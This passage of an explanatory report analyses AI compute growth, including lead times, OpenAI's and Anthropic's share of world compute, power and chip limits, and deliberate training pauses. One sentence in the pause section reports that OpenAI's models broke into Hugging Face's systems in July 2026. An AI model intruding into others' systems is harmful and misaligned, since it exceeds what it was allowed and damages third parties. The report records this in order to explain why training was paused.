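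| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded from these figures that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Longer lead times slow growth if investors are cautious. An investor who is unsure of the returns will pay for one expansion and wait to see whether it earns money before paying for the next, and that wait is longer for larger projects.

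Longer lead times slow the growth of compute but don't stop it. Suppose each step is a tenfold increase and nobody orders the next step until the last one is running. Compute then grows tenfold a year with a lead time of one year, 3.2-fold with two years, 2.2-fold with three and 1.8-fold with four.

Epoch AI applied the idea to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute. Its compute stock had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, based on yearly spending that rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it until about 2035, implying average growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year.

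Growth then sped up. OpenAI's spending on compute is set to triple from 2025 to 2026, and Anthropic's rose 3.8-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

One reason may be that investors did not wait for evidence, since suppliers' guarantees let Anthropic borrow before its revenue took off. Anthropic also avoided some construction time by renting xAI's existing Colossus 1 data centre, whose first phase xAI had built in 122 days. Epoch AI had acknowledged that fast construction could weaken the effect, and wrote that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

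It is too early to reject the estimate, because most of the predicted delay comes at scales that nobody has reached. Epoch AI now finds that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years, which is within the range it estimated earlier. OpenAI has forecast that its data centres will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in power since 2025. That would be a small slowdown from the earlier threefold growth.

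Lead times affect a developer's total compute more directly than its largest run. Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers devoted more of their chips to them. Between GPT-4.5 and Astra, OpenAI's largest run grew more slowly than that even as its total compute multiplied, so an overall shortage of chips can't fully explain the slower growth.

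### Outgrowing the world's supply of compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the AI chip industry. They can do this only while other users can give up existing chips or buy less of the new supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how long this could last.

By the end of 2025, buyers had acquired AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Epoch AI estimated the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20%.

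Suppose the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4 ÷ 3 each year:

share after n years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^n

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the world total growing 2.5-fold a year. That is the rate at which Epoch AI found new chip capacity growing in November 2026, down from about sixfold in 2023.

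| Years from the start | Share if the world total triples each year | Share if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | Over 100% |

In Epoch AI's version, the two companies would have more than 80% of the world's AI compute after five years and all of it about seven months later. If supply grew more slowly, they would have all of it in less than three and a half years. Getting more would become difficult well before then, because Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute and have their own uses for it, including running the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Google could rent more of its chips to Anthropic, but only by using fewer itself or renting fewer to other customers.

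Once no room is left, the two companies can grow only as fast as the world total, which would still be fast at 2.5-fold or threefold a year. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its compute every year. Epoch AI estimates that this would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. Such investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world economy. Doubling it every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would take it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow far faster.

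Compute would not immediately stop growing if chip purchases leveled off. The world's stock tripled in 2025, when buyers added the equivalent of about 13 million H100s. If they bought the same amount of computing power every year and retired nothing, the stock would grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third.

### Power and chip factories

Electricity and chip manufacturing determine how fast the world total can grow. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so developers look for sites that already have a big grid connection. Anthropic's five sites belong to different projects in different power markets, so several can be built at once. A power shortage in one region can therefore delay a data centre without stopping growth elsewhere,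 though a single training run is harder to organise when its chips are far apart.

Chip production could also limit growth, because factories are slow to expand. The machines needed to expand existing plants take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and reaching full production takes longer. According to a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, AI chips were using only 5–10% of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2025. AI could therefore keep growing for some time by taking capacity from phones and other products. After that, growth would depend on new factories. Another commenter expected AI to reach this limit around 2028, but neither commenter gave detailed evidence for these figures.

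So far, scarcity has shown up mainly in rising chip rental prices, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but until they do, a developer's budget buys less computation.

### Choosing to wait

Developers can also stop training on purpose. OpenAI paused training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause, which lasted two weeks according to Kahn (2026).

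Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had reached, and it wanted time to make the model behave more reliably as intended and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

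Anthropic took other steps that left less time for research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

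Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research, which also leads to better models, continues during the delay.

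The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
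| 60–90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and the second row assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer halt than Amodei does, so it has some reason to emphasise how little six weeks achieves.

A six-week delay has little effect on training compute. If the compute used in the largest runs is growing fivefold a year, the delay leaves it about 17% below trend until it catches up. Anthropic's spending may not fall at all. Six weeks of compute costs it about $4.5 billion at its third-quarter rate, and it owes most of that whether or not it is pretraining a model.

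A lasting plateau would require a much stronger measure. Amodei proposes letting the US government block training that poses an unacceptable risk, but calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project favours limiting the compute that companies use for AI research, and would pause that research while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. A binding cap of that kind could hold training compute flat for years while developers still had the money, chips and customers to expand it.
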